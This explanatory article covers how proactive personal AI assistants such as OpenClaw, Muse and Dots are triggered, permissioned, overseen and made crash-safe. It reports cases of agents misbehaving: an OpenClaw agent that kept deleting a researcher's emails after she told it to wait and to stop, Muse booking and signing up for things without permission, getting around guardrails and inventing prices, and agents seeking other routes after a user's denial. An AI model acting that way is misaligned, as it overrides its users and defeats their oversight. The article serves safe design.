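# Keeping personal AI assistants safe when they act unprompted

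## How personal assistants come to act without being asked

A personal AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model to handle one person's affairs. It reads the person's email, calendar and files, and can use the same connections to send messages, make bookings and, in some cases, spend money. Until recently, such programs mostly waited for a request. A growing number now also act without one. They run on timers, carry out jobs that the user set up weeks before, and message people who have not written to them. An *unprompted action* is a message or operation that the assistant starts without a user request at that moment, even if the user scheduled it earlier. For example, a reminder that the user set in March for June is an unprompted action when it arrives.

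OpenAI took ChatGPT in this direction in September 2025 with a feature called Pulse. According to Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025), Pulse does research for the user and delivers the results as cards, drawing on past chats and any email or calendar the user has connected. Products built wholly around acting unprompted came a year later. Meta launched Muse in September 2026 and describes it as an agent that makes unprompted suggestions, continues long tasks while the app is closed, and contacts the user again when there is news or a step to approve. OpenAI introduced Dots the same month. A Dot can look into a software bug as soon as someone mentions it in Slack, or notice an unsent invoice and prepare it for approval, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026). Dots were first available on two of the more expensive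 subscriptions. They have since reached ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide and are on by default for Enterprise customers, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

In *Profoundly Proactive*, Siegler (2026) describes Instinct, GrokBot, Copilot and Anthropic's Duet as part of the same wave of proactive assistants. He thinks proactive contact will make these assistants last, because most people do not know what to ask for. This is an informed hunch from an investor and columnist, based on his own early testing. He also expects users to switch off a service that contacts them too often.

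The idea long predates language models. Yorke-Smith, Saadati and colleagues (2009), in *Like an intuitive and courteous butler*, built a desktop agent for task management with a separate layer that looked for actions that might help the user and worked out when it was appropriate to perform them. That layer drew on an explicit theory of what users want and a model of helpfulness, which the researchers compiled into "assistance patterns". Today's assistants can leave much of this judgement to a language model with a few lines of instructions in plain English.

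### What wakes the assistant

A language model produces output when a program sends it text, and does nothing in between. An assistant that seems to act by itself is therefore a model plus an ordinary program that keeps running and calls the model at certain moments. The best example is OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own devices, because its code and documentation are public. OpenClaw calls this program the Gateway. OpenClaw's *How automations work* explains that schedules run in the Gateway, not in the model, so no scheduled task runs while the Gateway is down.

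Whatever wakes the assistant is a *trigger*, and it can be a clock time, a periodic check or an outside event.

Clock times are the simplest trigger. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* lists single timestamps ("in 20 minutes"), fixed intervals and cron expressions, a compact notation for recurring times. A schedule can run exactly as written and still send a message at the wrong time. For example, someone who wants a job to run at 9 am on the 15th only if that is a Monday will naturally write a cron expression that runs it on every 15th and every Monday, five or six times a month instead of at most once. Time zones can also cause this, because OpenClaw reads a one-off time without a time zone as UTC but reads a cron expression without one in the time zone of the machine that hosts the Gateway.

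The periodic check is called the *heartbeat*. The model wakes at regular intervals, reads a checklist and decides whether anything needs doing. The schedule determines only when the model checks, so a check may lead to no action.

An outside event can be a new email, a message from another online service or the end of a long computation. OpenClaw's *Automations* covers Gmail notifications and webhooks, which are requests that another service sends over the web to trigger an action. OpenClaw also has condition watchers, which combine a clock with an event. A small script runs as often as every thirty seconds, compares its findings with those from the last run, and starts the model only if a condition holds, such as a changed status.

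Meta and OpenAI have written much less about what triggers Muse and Dots than about what they do for people. Judging by the examples, outside events such as the Slack bug seem to trigger some actions, and a set time seems to trigger others, such as the morning report from the user's calendar that TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching* mentions.

### One wake-up from start to finish

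OpenClaw's heartbeat has changed several times. The version below is the one in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* as of July 2026.

By default the timer runs out every 30 minutes, or every hour with some ways of logging in to Anthropic's models. Before calling the model, the Gateway makes a few checks in code. If the owner has set active hours and the time falls outside them, the Gateway skips the wake-up. If the owner hasn't set any, heartbeats run all night. If other scheduled work is running, the Gateway tries again later. If the checklist file, HEARTBEAT.md, exists but is empty, it skips the wake-up to save the cost of a model call. If there is no such file, the Gateway calls the model anyway and leaves the decision to it.

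Next the Gateway sends the model a fixed prompt with instructions to read HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly, and reply HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needs attention. The prompt also includes the line "Do not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats." It arrives as a user message, although no user wrote it. The Gateway flags the run internally as a heartbeat, but the model has to infer from the prompt's wording that a timer, not a person, triggered the run.

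The checklist is ordinary text. With OpenClaw's three-line sample, the model should scan the inboxes for anything urgent, send a light check-in if it is daytime and nothing else is pending, and, if a task has stalled, write down what is missing and ask the owner next time. The model works through the list using whatever tools the owner has connected. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) gives replying to an email, running a script and messaging the user as examples of what a heartbeat can lead to. A sent email is an *external effect*, a change outside the assistant that a restart does not undo.

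If the model's reply starts or ends with HEARTBEAT_OK, the Gateway removes that marker and discards the remaining text if it is 300 characters or shorter. A wake-up with nothing to report therefore leaves no trace in the user's chat. However, the rule can also discard a real alert. If the model writes "Time to take your tablet" followed by HEARTBEAT_OK, the reminder is short enough that the Gateway discards it. OpenClaw instructs the model to leave HEARTBEAT_OK out of alerts, but a model can fail to follow an instruction. The more robust option is a tool call in which the model specifies whether to notify the user and with what text. When the model makes that call, the Gateway follows it and ignores the text rule.

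The default destination for a reply that isn't discarded is "none", so the heartbeat runs but no outside channel receives the result. To have replies delivered, the owner has to choose a particular channel or "last", which means the channel with the most recent contact. This setting governs only the reply. If the model sends an email through a tool during the turn, the email is still sent, whatever the setting.

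OpenClaw used separate scheduled jobs, which it called cron jobs and now calls automations, for tasks that had to happen at a particular time. According to the August 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Automation*, a job runs at an exact time and can use a fresh session with no conversation history, while a heartbeat runs at an approximate time in the main session, with the whole conversation in view. However, OpenClaw spreads jobs due on the hour over up to five minutes unless the user opts out. Other developers make the same distinction, including Nous Research for its Hermes agent in *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*.

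The Gateway stores each job's definition, current state and run history in a database on disk, so a restart does not lose the schedule. A *durable task record*, which some people call a task spine, is a list of tasks and their progress, stored outside the model's context (the text available to the model during a call) so that work can resume after a crash.

Since August 2026 OpenClaw has moved work out of the heartbeat and into these jobs. In the October version of OpenClaw's *Automation*, the heartbeat still runs every 30 minutes by default, but as a job in the common scheduler. The advice for checking an inbox every half hour has changed from using the heartbeat to creating a job. Release v2026.8.1 also ended an experiment in which OpenClaw automatically extracted follow-ups from conversations and delivered them through the heartbeat. Users who want a follow-up must now schedule one. OpenClaw,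 at least, is moving towards fewer actions inferred by a model and more that a person can find in a list, edit and delete.

Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks in early 2026, with twenty researchers giving them tasks and trying to break them. Scheduled tasks often failed to run. Much of what looked autonomous involved a person who noticed the failure and restarted the job, or who messaged the agent to check its email. An agent could write itself a to-do list in HEARTBEAT.md and work through it one wake-up at a time, but the agents very rarely did this. They asked their owners for detailed instructions instead, even when an owner had told them to act autonomously. Bugs explain part of this, but after an upgrade on 10 February fixed some of them, the researchers still did not see agents make such plans without explicit instructions. Six agents on early software are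 weak evidence of how often a Dot or Muse takes the initiative today, and the makers of those products clearly intend them to take it often. The finding about scheduled tasks probably applies better to those products, since a scheduler can stop without anyone noticing, whichever model the assistant uses.

### What is different when nobody has just asked

A request typed ten seconds ago is evidence that the person is awake, wants this thing now and will probably read the answer. If the assistant has misunderstood, the person can correct it in the next message. An assistant acting unprompted has neither that evidence nor that chance to be corrected.

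An assistant that acts unprompted may be following an old instruction. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* says that users may get tips for a project they have already completed. An outdated tip is a small nuisance, but an outdated payment, such as rent on a flat the user has left, is more serious. OpenClaw tries to prevent this with a line in its prompt about not repeating old tasks. A job that runs in a fresh session cannot pick up tasks from an old chat, but it will also miss that the user called off the plan in last night's chat, unless the assistant's stored memory happens to include it. A heartbeat in the main session can see last night's chat, along with all the old material that the prompt warns against.

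Nobody is likely to be watching, either. TechRadar's *AI can be dangerous without being evil* argues that every automated action may remove another opportunity for someone to intervene. Silence is also hard to interpret, because a heartbeat that found nothing, a reminder that the Gateway discarded and a Gateway that crashed all look the same on the user's phone. OpenClaw's advice on writing condition watchers notes that a watcher that goes quiet when its own check fails "looks healthy while broken".

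The assistant's scheduler has the time of day, but no information about whether the user is in a meeting, in hospital or at a funeral. Active hours can keep a message from arriving at 3 am, but they don't prevent a cheerful message from arriving in the afternoon on a terrible day for the user.

People use "reliability" and "safety" interchangeably in everyday speech, so both terms need exact definitions here. *Reliability* is the probability that a system does what someone specified it to do. A reliable assistant sends the eight o'clock reminder on time every day, including the day after a crash. *Safety* is the absence of unacceptable harm, whether or not the system did what someone specified. If an assistant fails to send a message it was told to send, and that message would have hurt somebody, the assistant was unreliable but safe in that instance.

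### An example with four tasks

For example, a user with one assistant asked it, in a single conversation in January, to look after four things. The assistant stored each in its durable task record with a clock time as the trigger.

| Task | When it runs | What the assistant does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rent | 1st of each month, 9 am | Pays the landlord from the user's bank account |
| Medicine | Every day, 8 am | Reminds the user to take a tablet |
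| Exercise | Every Saturday, 10 am | Encourages the user to go for a run |
| Partner's birthday | Once a year, a week before the date | Reminds the user to plan something |

Only the rent task moves money. The other three end by sending a message to the user's phone. The model writes a new message each time, based on the instruction the user gave in January.

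## Deciding what the assistant may do alone

To pay the rent and send the reminders, the assistant in the example needs access to a bank account and a way to reach the user's phone. Bank access lets it do far more than pay one landlord, so before it works unattended, someone has to decide which actions it may take alone, which it may only prepare, and which it may never take.

### Sorting the possible actions

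The list of actions should start with everything each connection makes possible, including things nobody plans to ask for. An email connection may let the assistant read, label, archive, send and delete messages. Reading belongs on the list because an assistant that has read a private message can repeat it in the wrong place.

The next step is to ask whether the user can undo each action and for how long, how much could be lost before somebody notices a mistake, and whom else the action affects. A mistaken $5 purchase, for example, costs $240 a day if it recurs at every half-hourly heartbeat. Effects on other people matter because they never agreed to deal with an assistant. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who lets the coding agent Claude Code work on his own code without asking him. When it reviews a proposed code change on his behalf, he goes back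 to checking each review himself.

Each action then gets one of three levels. "Do alone" is for actions that cost little, are easy to undo and don't affect others. With "prepare and ask", the assistant does everything except the last step, then waits for approval. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives an example from an Alibaba agent that operates phones and computers. When a flight cancellation notice arrives, the agent looks for alternatives, checks them against the user's calendar and presents a plan, but rebooks only after the user approves. "Never" is for actions where the damage from one mistaken approval would outweigh the convenience.

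For the example user, the result might look like this:

| Possible action | Can the user undo it? | Plausible worst cost | Who else it affects | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft ideas for the partner's birthday | Yes | A few wasted minutes | Nobody | Do alone |
| Send a reminder to the user's phone | No | Usually small | Usually nobody | Do alone |
| Pay the usual rent to the usual account | Rarely | One month's rent | Landlord | Do alone, within fixed limits |
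| Pay a different amount of rent | Rarely | The difference, or more | Landlord | Prepare and ask |
| Book a restaurant for the birthday | Sometimes | A deposit | Partner, restaurant | Prepare and ask |
| Add a new payee to the bank account | Yes, until money leaves | The whole balance | Nobody | Never |
| Change the dose in the medicine reminder | No, once the user has taken it | Serious illness | Nobody | Never |

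Two rows are debatable. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta recommends human confirmation before its Muse Wonder models take irreversible actions. Taken literally, that would cover every reminder, because a user can't unread a message. A reminder that needs its own approval is useless, so "do alone" is the sensible level. But "usually small" depends on the day the user is having, which nobody could foresee in January. The level permits reminders in general but doesn't determine whether a particular one should go out this morning.

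Liu, Liu and Zhang (2026) argue in *nanoMuse*, a report on an open-source counterpart to Muse, that an agent should never remember a payment approval, however often the user says "always". That is a good rule for shopping, but it seems too strict for rent, where a fixed sum goes to a fixed account. Banks have long handled such payments with standing orders. A standing order would be safer than having the agent pay, whether it remembers the approval or asks each time, because no model takes part in it.

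### Permissions that last, and requests that nobody answers

A standing permission lets the assistant repeat a kind of action without asking each time. It needs a scope and an expiry date. For rent payments, the scope could be "up to $900, to this account, once per calendar month", and the expiry date could be the end of the lease. Liu and colleagues suggest that a person should be able to state the scope in one sentence, and to view and revoke all their standing permissions in a list.

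The usual "always allow" button is much cruder. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that it silently widens what the user has trusted the agent to do. People seem willing to grant narrower permissions if the software offers them. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a permission system called ConLeash on sixteen people and found that they granted scoped permissions 3.5 times as often as with the comparison prompts. Some wrote prohibitions, such as never touching files outside one folder. Others wrote lists of what was allowed, such as sending email only to addresses at one company. Lists of what is allowed are better for unattended work, since a prohibition covers only the dangers the user thought of.

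Permissions can also become outdated. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) recounts that Michael and Roesner compared 21 research proposals and five commercial agents and found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context. An expiry date helps with changes that the user can foresee. But if a permission to pay rent expires with the lease in August and the user unexpectedly moves out in April, the permission stays valid for four months too long. Catching this requires a *run-time check*, which tests whether a stored task is still wanted, permitted and timely just before it runs.

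The assistant will sometimes need approval while the user is asleep, on a plane or ill. It should treat silence as a no and keep the work it has prepared. The request also needs a deadline, because circumstances may change before the user answers. If the user approves a new flight six hours after the request, the fare may no longer exist, so the assistant has to check the price again and, if it has changed, ask again. An approval should cover exactly the action the user saw. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites work by Wang on "approval laundering", in which the action a user approves differs from the one the agent carries out.

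The assistant should not look for another route either after a user denies a request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, reports that agents try alternative paths by design after a denial. This is useful if the agent finds a way to do the job without opening a sensitive file, but it is overreach if the user objected to the job itself.

Doing nothing can also cause harm. If the rent rises by $20 and the assistant first asks about it at 9 am on the 1st, the payment will be late if the user doesn't answer in time. Asking on the 25th gives the user several days to reply. The user can also choose a fallback in advance, such as having the assistant send a second request by text message, or pay the old amount on time and leave the difference until the user answers. The assistant may only use a fallback that the user has already permitted.

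### The deleted inbox

Once these levels are decided, somebody still has to make the assistant keep to them. The easiest way is to tell the model, but that can fail, as Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, found in February 2026.

Yue ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini at home. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), she says she told it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting anyway. Her screenshots show that she asked at 6:00 pm what it was doing and told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, while it kept issuing commands to clear out old mail. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Fortune covered the case in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026).

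Yue attributed this to compaction, in which the program replaces older parts of a conversation with a shorter version when it grows too long for the model's context. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. By her account, her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which dropped the instruction to wait, so the model continued the clean-up with no rule about asking.

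The explanation is plausible, but it is Yue's own interpretation. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reported that when she later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied "Yes, I remember. And I violated it". That reply is weak evidence against her account, because her question restated the instruction and the model could simply agree with it. She had removed every "be proactive" line she could find in the agent's files, but she told a commenter that she might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The damage was probably smaller than some retellings suggest. The researcher Kate Crawford spoke of an entire inbox at the Mobile World Congress, but the agent's own message mentioned hundreds of emails that it had archived or moved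 to the bin, and Gmail normally keeps binned messages for 30 days.

Yue had just made a request and was watching her phone. If the same thing had happened during a 3 am heartbeat, nobody would have typed "stop".

### Instructions and enforced limits

The agent apologised and wrote the rule into its memory file. A file survives compaction better than a chat message does, but it is still text that the model may not follow. An *enforced limit* is a restriction applied by program code, whatever the model produces. Yue's inbox could have had a connection with permission to read and label mail but not delete it, or a program that held every deletion until she pressed a button. A stop button that halts the process directly, instead of sending the model another message, would have let her stop the agent without running to the Mac mini.

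Where the code runs also matters, because a limit is only firm if it is stored somewhere the assistant cannot write to. Microsoft, writing about agents in companies, argues that a prompt cannot guarantee what an agent will do, and that the agent can bypass any control within its reach with a single tool call. For example, an assistant that can use the command line on the machine that stores its settings may be able to edit its own spending limit. A limit that the assistant cannot change still holds even if the assistant follows text planted in an email or web page to redirect it.

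Code can easily compare an account number or an amount with a stored value, but it cannot easily tell whether a polite email to the landlord gives away something private. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents can stay within their permissions and still go beyond what the user intended. Instructions therefore still matter within those limits, and it remains an open question whether such boundary checks are enough to make proactive action safe.

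### How Meta says Muse works

Muse is the best-documented attempt to build these limits into a consumer product. In Meta's account, *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026) admits that any such agent will make mistakes and that people will sometimes attack it through the data it reads. Meta aimed to limit the damage when either happens.

Each user gets a virtual machine, a computer emulated in software, in Meta's cloud. Meta divides the machine into two areas. The agent, its tools and the user's working files sit in one, an isolated runtime that Sheasha calls a cell. Full administrator rights inside the cell do not extend outside it. The services that matter most for security run in the other area, including separate models that inspect the main model's inputs and outputs.

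Everything the agent exchanges with the outside world passes through a component called the Sentinel. Liu and colleagues, who drew on Meta's public documents to describe how Muse works, quote its central rule: "Muse proposes actions, but only Sentinel can grant permission". Suppose Muse needs to email a plumber. The model writes the email and requests permission to send it, but it has only a placeholder for the account's credential. The Sentinel compares the request with the permissions the user has given. It also checks whether the process behind the request has read any of the user's data. Only a process that hasn't can proceed without a prompt, and only within a narrow policy. If the Sentinel needs an answer from the user, it sends the question directly to the user's app instead of relying on the model to relay it in the conversation. Once the user approves, the system replaces the placeholder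 with the real credential as the request leaves the machine, so the model never sees the credential.

The user's approval can cover one action, one session, one task or a period of time, or it can stand until the user withdraws it. Meta says in its guide for British users that every purchase needs approval. According to Liu and colleagues' reading of Meta's documents, a detector makes Muse ask for approval, showing the exact amount, before it pays with a stored card. For other tasks, users can let Muse act without asking and decide how long that lasts. They can also let it read email without letting it send any. Meta says that Muse keeps a full record of what it has done and plans to do, along with every permission the user has approved. For unattended work, the list of planned actions may be more useful than the record of past ones, because it lets the user find and cancel a job they had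 forgotten.

With this design, compaction could not have removed the check on Yue's inbox, because the check does not depend on the model's context. But the check would not have helped if she had earlier given standing permission to delete mail.

### What people outside the design team found

Liu and colleagues also read what they describe as a copy of Muse's production prompt, which instructs the model that an approval covers only what the person approved and that it must not bypass an approval card. Meta therefore appears to combine instructions with enforced limits. The three researchers, who are at Zhejiang University, are building an alternative to Muse, and reading its design doesn't show how well it works in practice.

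On launch day, 8 September, Katie Paul of Reuters reported on internal posts by Meta employees who had been testing Muse, and their experiences were mixed. One said Muse had been so useful in arranging a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia that it had become "the third participant". Another described how an agent, asked to identify toys in photos of a child's birthday party, got around guardrails and exposed someone's private iCloud photos. A third had asked Muse to watch for tickets that sell out quickly, but it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes, silently ignored other errors and sometimes switched the monitoring off for no apparent reason. Meta had delayed the launch in April to make the product more secure, and one of its vice presidents told Reuters that the extra work had brought it to "the minimum bar" for release.

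In November Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions, in a story carried by The Straits Times as *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. An employee wrote that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. If accurate, this is hard to reconcile with approval for every purchase. Perhaps the booking used a card already on file with Airbnb, which a detector for Muse's own stored cards might miss, but this is a guess. Another employee said Muse had signed them up for dog insurance at $888 a month instead of $200, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta alertaron que Muse, el agente de IA, accedió a* (2026). Other posts described Muse making up prices for things that people then bought, and an approval screen doesn't protect someone relying on a false price.

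The best-supported finding is that Muse could read messages in the messaging app Signal. After an employee complained that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's Signal message, Reuters repeated the test with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit. On an Android phone, Muse read the messages using its permission to see notifications. On an Apple laptop, it combined accessibility and screenshot permissions. The same requests failed on an iPhone. Users had granted those permissions during setup, so Muse was arguably within its limits, but the employee did not recall agreeing to this. The list of possible actions therefore has to start from what each permission makes possible. Apple has since restricted how Mac software can use the accessibility tools.

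Meta called the cases isolated incidents and said that many of the strange messages were hallucinations, or invented content, which it had already addressed. It also pointed out that employees use different versions from the public, as Infobae reported. The internal complaints don't show how common these problems are across more than 10 million downloads. But Muse doesn't need permission to invent content, so invented messages would be a problem even if the Sentinel worked perfectly. In one possible case, an employee received a message about fishing weather that included two bank balances he said were not his. Reuters could not establish whether the figures were another person's or invented.

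### People who approve without reading

"Prepare and ask" relies on the user reading the request. The main objection to it is that frequent requests train people to click yes without paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

Older research on phones and websites also suggests that users pay little attention to permission prompts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues in which few users noticed or understood the permission screens shown during app installation. With agents, only 3 of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of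 them, the user had let the agent act without prompts, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This rate alone proves little about how carefully they check commands, because a perfectly careful person would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were harmless. A test with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. In one that Anthropic ran, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, according to the blog Hyrax. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The low early rate suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem and that many people could not tell which commands were dangerous to begin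 with.

One response is to have software review the commands. In the same test, an automated classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%, and let 116 through. That miss rate may be acceptable for code in a repository with backups, but it is too high for payments. Anthropic was making the classifier the default in its product, so the result needs independent confirmation.

Another option is to ask users better questions. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that a prompt show whether the user can recover from the action, and warn more strongly when they can't. Asking about a whole plan instead of each step also helps. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Users who reject that many plans are probably reading them, though plans may also be wrong more often.

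The evidence on agents comes mostly from programmers, who may face hundreds of prompts in a session. A request to approve one changed rent payment, with the amount and the landlord's name in plain words, is easier to judge and much rarer. Such requests will stay rare only if the assistant asks about few things. A heartbeat every 30 minutes could produce 48 requests a day, each arriving while the user is busy with something else. If the user has approved the same request twenty times, a narrow standing permission may be appropriate, but the user should grant it explicitly. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust, so software should not infer permission from it.

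The rent arrangement in the example is a form of plan approval. The user agreed once, in January, to a payee, a maximum, a frequency and an end date, and the assistant can pay each month without asking again. The assistant has to store those terms with the task so that code can check each payment against them before any money moves.

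## Recording scheduled tasks so that they survive a crash

The conversation in which the user agreed to the rent terms is an unreliable place to keep them, because compaction can remove them, as it apparently removed Yue's instruction to wait. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists dropped user constraints among the ways compaction goes wrong. In *Memory as Infrastructure*, Helwig (2026) describes eight months of work with Claude Code on one large codebase and reports a subtler loss, in which compaction keeps the plan but drops the reason for it.

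Keeping the text in context isn't enough either. In three consecutive sessions of Helwig's project, the model proposed building a component that already existed, although the design documents were in its context each time.

Some agents keep notes in a file instead. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces an instruction file that tells the model to store the times of its last email, calendar and weather checks in a small data file. If the model fails to update the file, it checks the weather twice, which does no harm. If it failed to record a rent payment, it could pay the rent twice. For tasks with consequences, program code should therefore write the record and enforce its rules, and the model should be able to change the record only through that code.

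### What the record contains

A recurring task needs one entry for its definition and another for each run, so that "March is paid" and "April is not" can both be true. The run due on 1 March might look like this:

| Field | Example | What it is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Rent for the flat the user lives in | Noticing later that the user has moved |
| Who asked | The user, in the app, on 12 January | Telling the user's wishes from text in an email |
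| Permission | Up to $900, to this account, once per calendar month | Comparing the payment with what the user allowed |
| Due time | 1 March, 9 am, in the user's time zone | Starting the run |
| Expiry | This run on 5 March, the whole task on 31 August | Stopping late or outdated runs |
| Status | Waiting | Deciding what may happen next |
| Attempts | 0 of 3 | Stopping endless retries |

The model shouldn't fill in the "who asked" field in a scheduled task's record. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) catalogues the decisions involved in building a harness, the program that turns a language model's replies into actions. Joshi's design marks messages that the user types and treats everything else, including the model's own output, as untrusted. Without such a mark, an email asking for $900 could become a task that appears to have the user's authority.

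The attempts field limits how many times the program retries a task that crashes it. Without this limit, the program would run the same task after every restart, crash again and never reach a medicine reminder queued behind it.

The code should also permit only certain changes of status:

| Status | Meaning | May change to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting | No work has begun | Claimed, cancelled, skipped |
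| Claimed | One process has reserved the run | Waiting, started, cancelled, skipped |
| Started | The process has stored what it is about to do | Done, failed, in doubt |
| In doubt | The request may have gone out, with no known result | Done or failed, once somebody finds out |
| Failed | The action definitely did not happen | Waiting, if attempts remain |
| Done, cancelled or skipped | The run is over | Nothing |

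A payment's recorded status can't change from "started" to "cancelled", because the money may already be moving. If the user presses "cancel" then, the assistant should say that it may be too late and that stopping the payment is a new action that involves the bank.

The "cancelled" state is also final, so a restart cannot revive a run that the user called off. Joshi lists this as a real hazard, which can happen when the order to stop exists only in the memory of the process that crashed. Joshi scored Crewroom, the author's own harness, against a 30-item checklist. It passed eleven items, failed fourteen and was not tested on five. It passed the item on resuming after a crash but failed the one on stopping everywhere when the user says stop.

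### Preventing two workers from running one task

The process that carries out due tasks is a *worker*, and there can be more than one. A restart may launch a new worker while the old one is stuck but has not exited, or the user may run the assistant on a laptop and a home server that share one record. At 9 am, both workers read in the record that the rent payment is due.

Each worker must therefore claim the run before doing anything else. It sends the database a request to change the status to "claimed" only if the status is still "waiting". The database handles these requests one at a time, so only one worker succeeds. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host* (Jia, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar rule by having 100 processes register the same name at the same moment. One succeeded and the other 99 were refused.

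A worker's claim on a task also needs a time limit. Suppose a worker creates a lock file when it starts and deletes it when it finishes. If the worker crashes in between, the file stays and blocks other workers, so the rent goes unpaid. A claim that expires after five minutes lets another worker take over.

But a slow worker may still be running when its claim lapses. If it waits six minutes for the model's reply, a second worker may take over and pay, and then the first one pays too. To reduce this risk, a worker should renew its claim while it works and check that the claim is still valid immediately before sending the payment request. The claim could still lapse in the short gap between the check and the request.

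An assistant that runs on one machine can avoid most of this. In *L3M* (2026), a single process advances the agent, and only that process writes to the log. Timers, incoming messages and finished tools just add signals to its queue. The process uses the log to determine what needs to be done next and starts each action once.

### Writing the intention before acting

A record that holds only the current status loses its history with every change. The alternative is an append-only event log, to which the program adds entries but never edits or deletes them. Databases have long relied on a related technique, write-ahead logging. As *LogAct* (2026) explains, the database writes a description of each transaction to a log before it changes the stored data. An assistant can do the same with its actions:

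| Time | Log entry |
| --- | --- |
| 9:00:00 | March rent is due |
| 9:00:01 | Worker A claims the run until 9:05:01 |
| 9:00:02 | Run-time check passed |
| 9:00:03 | Worker A intends to pay $900 to the landlord's account |
| 9:00:06 | Bank confirmed the payment |

Worker A sends the request to the bank at 9:00:04. After a restart, a worker reads the entries in order to work out the current status of every run.

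*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a whole assistant built this way. It keeps ten append-only stores, including one for tasks and one for email, and computes its current state by reading the entries back in order. Separate supervisor processes restart any part that crashes. Over 23 days with one user, the system kept running through 714 timed-out model calls and several crashes without anyone stepping in, and Brady observed no corrupted data. This shows that the design can work outside a laboratory, but one instance run by its developer can't show how often it would fail for other people.

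By default, Springdrift loads the last 30 days of facts and past activity when it starts. A limit like that suits an activity history, but a task list has to go back as far as its oldest open task. For example, a user may ask in January to be reminded of a birthday in November.

The program must wait until the entry is safely on disk before it acts. It must also handle a crash halfway through a write, which leaves an incomplete last line that a poorly written program may misread or fail to read. It should also store a result before announcing it, as Jia and colleagues require in their system, Logos. Otherwise the user may see "rent paid" on the phone while the log has no record of the payment.

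### A crash at three points

Suppose worker A crashes at 9:00:02, before it stores its intention. It never sends a request without a stored intention, so no money can have moved. Once A's claim lapses, another worker can safely start from the beginning, including the run-time check.

If worker A instead crashes just after 9:00:03, it has stored the intention but not yet sent the request. Again no money has moved, so the next worker should pay. But it can't tell this from the log, which would look the same if A had crashed slightly later.

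That later crash happens at 9:00:05, after worker A has sent the request but before it has stored a result. The bank may have paid the landlord, refused the request or never received it. The payment is now an *in-doubt action*, an action whose request was sent but whose outcome the assistant doesn't know. A log entry reading "sending now" wouldn't help, because the worker could crash between writing that entry and sending the request.

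*Safe to Resume?* (2026) found that an agent recovering from a crash may repeat a payment or skip one it never made, depending on the order of its steps. It risks paying twice if it pays before recording the payment, and never paying if it records "paid" first. Storing an intention to pay avoids a false entry, but if the agent crashes before recording the result, the next worker still has to mark the run as in doubt, whether or not the payment was made. Resolving the doubt usually takes help from the bank, for example through an idempotency key, which lets the bank recognise a repeated request.

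### Snapshots and replay

A crash after 9:00:06 does no harm if the assistant recovers from its log, because the log contains the bank's confirmation. Recovering from a *snapshot*, a saved copy of the whole state at one moment, is less safe because the snapshot lacks anything that happened after the program saved it. A log keeps everything that reached the disk, but it takes longer to read as it grows, while a snapshot loads quickly. Programs can combine the two by loading the latest snapshot and then applying the later log entries. Springdrift keeps its logs and also saves its whole data directory every five minutes in Git, a version-control system.

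If an assistant restores a snapshot from 8:55 and ignores the log, it will list the March rent as "waiting" even though the bank paid it at 9:00. It will also restore a permission that the user revoked at 8:58. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, warns of both errors and reports that only 27 of the works offered any way to roll an agent back.

In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a coding agent and a simulated bank. They restored the agent to a checkpoint from before a money transfer, and in all ten trials the bank received the transfer twice. The bank checked for duplicates, but the model had made up a new reference number after the restore, so the second request looked like a new payment. Ten runs without a restore produced no duplicates, but this adds little evidence because the agent had no reason to repeat the transfer in those runs. The trials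 used only one model, Qwen3-32B, but the mechanism doesn't depend on anything peculiar to it.

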